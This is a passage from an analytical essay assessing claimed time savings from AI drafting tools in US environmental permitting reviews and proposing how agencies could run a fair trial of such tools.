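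| 1 to 5 hours, or up to roughly 15%, per subsection | OpenAI | Drafting parts of an EIS with a coding agent | Presumably drafting by hand | Experts' view of the potential |
| 42,000 staff hours a year | Army Corps, in Bloomberg Government | Routine work in a new permit system | Presumably the five systems it will replace | Forecast |
| 3 to 60 days | NTIA, in Bloomberg Government | The time an EA takes | Presumably NTIA's current timelines | Forecast |

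None of the five is a measured result with a published method. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory lists the 50% beside testers' remarks such as "Easy to navigate and use", which suggests it is an impression. Elsewhere in the same slides, the figure becomes "up to 50%" and covers comments and drafting as well as research. The laboratory doesn't define efficiency. A 50% gain could mean that a search takes half as long, or that staff do one and a half times as much in the same time, which would cut the time per search by only a third.

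The 94% figure may have some measurement behind it, since the laboratory also reports a processing speed of more than 2,500 comments an hour. But the developers estimate that a comment takes five minutes by hand, so a 94% saving would leave a specialist 18 seconds, enough to glance at the tool's label but not to reread much of the letter. Raab and colleagues left open whether experts could audit the tool's work without "undue burden". According to the slides, the tool also makes the work 50 to 100 times cheaper, but a 94% cut in hours would make it about 17 times cheaper at the same hourly cost.

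The choice of baseline can greatly change such a figure. According to Nally and colleagues, the consulting firm Jacobs told a 2025 workshop that four people had taken four weeks to work through 2,600 comments by hand. That is about 640 hours, or 15 minutes per comment, three times the laboratory's estimate. Jacobs said the job takes five or six hours with its AI tool once the system is tuned. Those hours cover managing the data and running the software, but apparently not the expert review that Jacobs says must follow.

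The Army Corps and NTIA figures are predictions for systems still in development. The 42,000 hours the Corps expects to save equal the work of 21 full-time employees, Domenech told Bloomberg Government. That is plausible, but replacing five old systems with one would probably save time even without AI. NTIA's highest estimate is 20 times its lowest, and its range is 1% to 16% of the time an assessment takes, which is about a year. NTIA also expects to cut costs by up to 50%, and the Coast Guard's system could save applicants and their consultants hundreds of hours. The Permitting Council made another forecast in October 2026, when it announced another $32 million and said projects "could break ground months sooner".

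### How the 15% was obtained

The 15% figure comes from an announcement OpenAI published on February 26, 2026. OpenAI wrote that 19 experts found that coding agents "have the potential" to save "as much as 1 to 5 hours per subsection", or up to roughly 15% of drafting time. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory repeats the claim in its slides and cites the DraftNEPABench paper beside it.

The paper contains neither figure. Acharya and colleagues timed the agents but didn't report how long experts needed to write the same sections by hand or to check and correct the agents' drafts. When PNNL announced the published paper in June, it mentioned only "potential for speeding up workflows". The 15% therefore seems to be the experts' estimate of what the agents could save, and neither organization has explained how the experts arrived at it.

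Such an estimate still has some value, because all 19 experts had worked on impact statements. If one hour is 15% of the work, a subsection takes about 7 hours by hand, and if five hours is 15%, it takes about 33, both of which are believable. But "up to 15%" gives only the maximum. The average could be much lower, since the experts found that some of Codex's drafts would take longer to fix than to write from scratch. Today's stronger models might save more time.

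OpenAI's figure is smaller than some claimed in other fields. *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing* (2025) tested a tool that drafts summaries for applications to begin human trials of a new drug. The tool produced one set in 3.7 hours and another in 2.6, compared with an estimated 100 hours by hand, a reported saving of about 97%. Those times cover only the work up to the first complete draft, and the 100-hour estimate came from past applications, not from writing the same documents by hand. If correcting the tool's draft took specialists 40 hours longer than correcting a colleague's, the saving on the first set would fall from 96% to 56%.

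### From a faster draft to a faster permit

Suppose the power line's review takes 36 months and drafting accounts for 30% of that, or 10.8 months. If AI cuts drafting time by 15%, the review shortens by 4.5%, or about 1.6 months. Even if drafting took no time, the review would last about 25 months. Faster drafting alone therefore could not reduce average approval times "from months to weeks," which OpenAI expects to happen eventually.

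The 1.6-month figure also holds only if nothing else is delaying the review while people write, because text finished early still has to wait for the rest. The biologist can't finish the section on the protected bird until surveyors have watched a nesting season. The Army Corps may still be working on the wetlands permit, and the company may take two months to answer a question about tower foundations.

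| Situation | Drafting time that holds up the review | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| Everything else is ready and waiting for the text | 10.8 months | 1.6 months |
| Half the drafting happens during field surveys | 5.4 months | 0.8 months |
| The same, and extra checking uses up a third of the saving | 5.4 months | 0.5 months |
| The wetlands permit arrives in month 36 whatever happens | None | None |

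Even 1.6 months may be too high, judging by the hours of writing saved. At five hours per subsection, AI would save at most 300 hours on an impact statement with 60 subsections. If ten specialists write at the same time, each would save 30 hours, less than a week of work. The saving reaches 1.6 months only if faster writing also reduces how long sections wait for a specialist to start them.

Saving a little time early in a review can occasionally prevent a much longer delay. If an early draft shows in February that a bird survey is missing, surveyors can still catch the spring nesting season, but if nobody notices until June, the project may lose most of a year. An agency might therefore save more time by using AI to look for missing surveys in the first month than by using it to write faster in the twentieth month.

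### Fear of losing in court

The law professor Nicholas Bagley doubts that writing speed is the main problem. Bagley (2026) reviewed the evidence in *The Costs of Federal Permitting* and concluded that permitting is a substantial drag on construction. Bagley argues that most of the cost comes from what agencies and developers do to guard against losing in court. Agencies make their reviews "bulletproof" by studying more than they otherwise would, while developers allow for delays and avoid projects likely to attract lawsuits. Bagley expects little from time limits or shorter periods for suing, and thinks that only changing the incentives created by court review would make much difference. The permitting law that the president signed on December 3, about a month after Bagley's paper, includes deadlines and a shorter period for suing over energy projects.

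"Most" is a judgment here, not a measured share. Bagley says existing studies can't reliably estimate the total burden, because they can't count projects that nobody proposed and because agencies might do much of the same work even if Congress repealed the permitting laws.

The fear has some basis. A lawsuit takes a median of 18 months even when the project's opponents lose, according to Liscow's *Reforming Permitting to Build Infrastructure* (2025). The Progressive Policy Institute's *9 Ideas for Permitting Reform* (2025) cites an analysis by the research institute Resources for the Future, which found that opponents had challenged nearly a third of solar projects and about half of wind projects undergoing NEPA review. Many of these challenges added around 15 months.

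I infer that if agencies write long reviews out of fear, using AI to write each page faster may lead them to write more pages. The legal page limits wouldn't prevent this because appendices don't count toward them. An agency could save 15% of the time it spends on every section and use that time to write three more appendices.

AI would help more if it made agencies less likely to lose in court. PNNL is testing two tools that might do this. PermitLex searches 857 federal court decisions on NEPA and picks out the faults judges found, and PermitReg checks whether a document's legal citations are correct and up to date. A lawyer who can see what satisfied judges in similar cases might feel safe stopping sooner. But opponents can search the same decisions for arguments, and PNNL's descriptions of the tools include no evidence that they reduce losses.

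An AI tool that adds errors could easily cost more time than it saves. If drafting with AI saves 1.6 months but raises the chance of an 18-month lawsuit by nine percentage points, the average project gains nothing. (The true break-even point is higher where construction can continue during the lawsuit.)

### Too few staff

The Federation of American Scientists sees staff capacity as the constraint on reviews and wants Congress to fund enough people to do them. Days before the permitting bill became law, the federation objected that it punished missed deadlines even when staff shortages or small budgets caused them. Under the version the Senate passed, the head of a key permitting agency could not travel more than 25 miles from headquarters if a deadline went unmet for long enough.

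Federal permitting jobs have fallen by 20% to 30% since the start of 2025, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need a U.S. Permitting Corps*. The memo proposes a corps of specialists who could join agency teams where needed, along with targeted hiring and training in digital tools. The economist Greg Wright writes in a draft study of agency workloads that a lack of capacity can delay projects even when agencies eventually approve them (Wright (2026)).

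AI therefore seems likely to help most in offices where applications wait for a specialist to become available. But the savings claimed so far are small compared with the staff losses. Suppose an office has gone from 100 people to 75, drafting takes 30% of their hours, and AI makes drafting 15% faster. The 75 people could then do the work of about 79.

A small time saving can still shorten a long queue considerably. In the simplest textbook model, when a team is busy 95% of the time, an application waits on average about 19 times as long as it takes to process. Cutting the work per application by 4.5% would roughly halve that wait. Real offices are more complicated, and the benefit disappears if managers respond by cutting more staff or if applications increase. The people who leave may also be the ones who could tell whether a draft is right.

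Bagley and the federation could both be right, since specialists who spend weeks making a review safe from lawsuits aren't available for the next application. An agency can tell which problem it has by recording what the project was waiting for in each month of a review. If it was usually waiting for a biologist, a drafting tool might help. If it was usually waiting for legal review, the agency should look at why its lawyers keep asking for more.

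### Designing a fair trial

To measure a drafting tool's effect, an agency should compare similar projects done with and without it. It should first match projects by type, size and level of review, then choose at random which ones get the tool, because managers who choose for themselves will tend to pick the easy projects. Matching by type matters because impact statements for solar projects finish faster than those for low-carbon projects in general, according to the Clean Air Task Force (2026), so a trial with more solar projects in the AI group would show a saving that AI didn't cause. Both groups should have the same deadlines, and the agency should measure time from when the company first applies, not from when the agency accepts the application.

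Measuring the effect on the length of whole reviews would take an unrealistic number of projects. If review times have a standard deviation of 12 months, the agency would need about 860 reviews in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a saving of 1.6 months. The two groups together would exceed the 1,326 low-carbon assessments and statements in the Clean Air Task Force's dataset. Staff hours per section are much easier to study. If sections take 20 hours on average with a standard deviation of 10, about 175 sections in each group would give the same chance of detecting a three-hour saving. Six impact statements could supply enough sections if the tool were used on half the sections in each. The agency could still record the length of every review, but it shouldn't expect a clear answer about whole reviews soon.

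A third group could get better templates and ordinary search software but no AI. At the 2025 workshop, someone asked whether new technology "could simply make a flawed system go faster" (Nally and colleagues). If the third group saves as much time as the group using AI, the agency can save that time without the extra checking.

**Staff time.** The count should include everyone's hours: preparing files, writing instructions, waiting for the tool, checking, correcting, legal review and any work by consultants. *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026) offers one example to follow. Its 13 authors used an AI tool to write a report on climate science, and the software logged 46 hours and 33 minutes across 104 versions, including the revisions. At one stage the AI's draft had 26 references, and the final report had 67. A measurement that stopped at the AI's draft would have missed the work of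 adding the others. Such a log can count idle minutes and miss proofreading done outside the tool, so a permitting office should also have staff keep short daily timesheets.

To measure quality, experts who don't know which sections involved AI should grade the versions that specialists signed, since those are what the public and the courts will see. An editor should first put all the sections in the same format, because a habit such as writing at length could reveal which ones involved AI. The graders should check claims against the sources and count serious errors and omissions separately. Before the trial starts, the agency should decide how many extra errors, if any, it would accept in return for the time saved, so that it isn't tempted to set the limit after seeing the results.

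**Corrections.** The office should record every change requested after sign-off, including those from EPA, cooperating agencies and the public, and how many hours each one takes to make. An error that takes ten minutes to fix in the first draft may take weeks to fix after the agency publishes the document.

**Court outcomes.** Six impact statements may lead to too few lawsuits to compare. Until there are more, lawyers who don't know which sections used AI could read the files and list the faults they would sue over. Their lists are only a substitute for rulings, so the agency should also follow every project until the deadline to sue has passed and any case has ended. For each case it loses, it should record whether the fault began with the tool, the specialist or a decision about what to study.

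**Predicted effects.** The hardest test is whether the review correctly predicted the project's effects on the environment. If the wildlife section predicts that the power line will kill two to six of the protected birds a year, surveyors can search for carcasses beneath the line for several years after construction and compare the results with the prediction. Nobody can test "no significant effect" this way, so both groups would have to state their main predictions as numerical ranges. The permit would also have to require the monitoring and specify who pays for it. If 40 of 50 predictions prove correct without AI and 30 of 50 with it, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 38 percentage points.

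Someone other than the tool's developer should run the trial, because Pacific Northwest National Laboratory is looking for commercial partners for PermitAI and OpenAI sells the agent it helped test. The evaluator should publish the plan in advance and count every section assigned to the tool, including those where staff discarded the AI's draft and started again. The agency should keep the same version of the tool throughout the drafting stage. That version will be long out of date by the time the bird counts come in, but the counts will still show whether specialists who worked from AI drafts predicted the line's effects as well as those who wrote their own.
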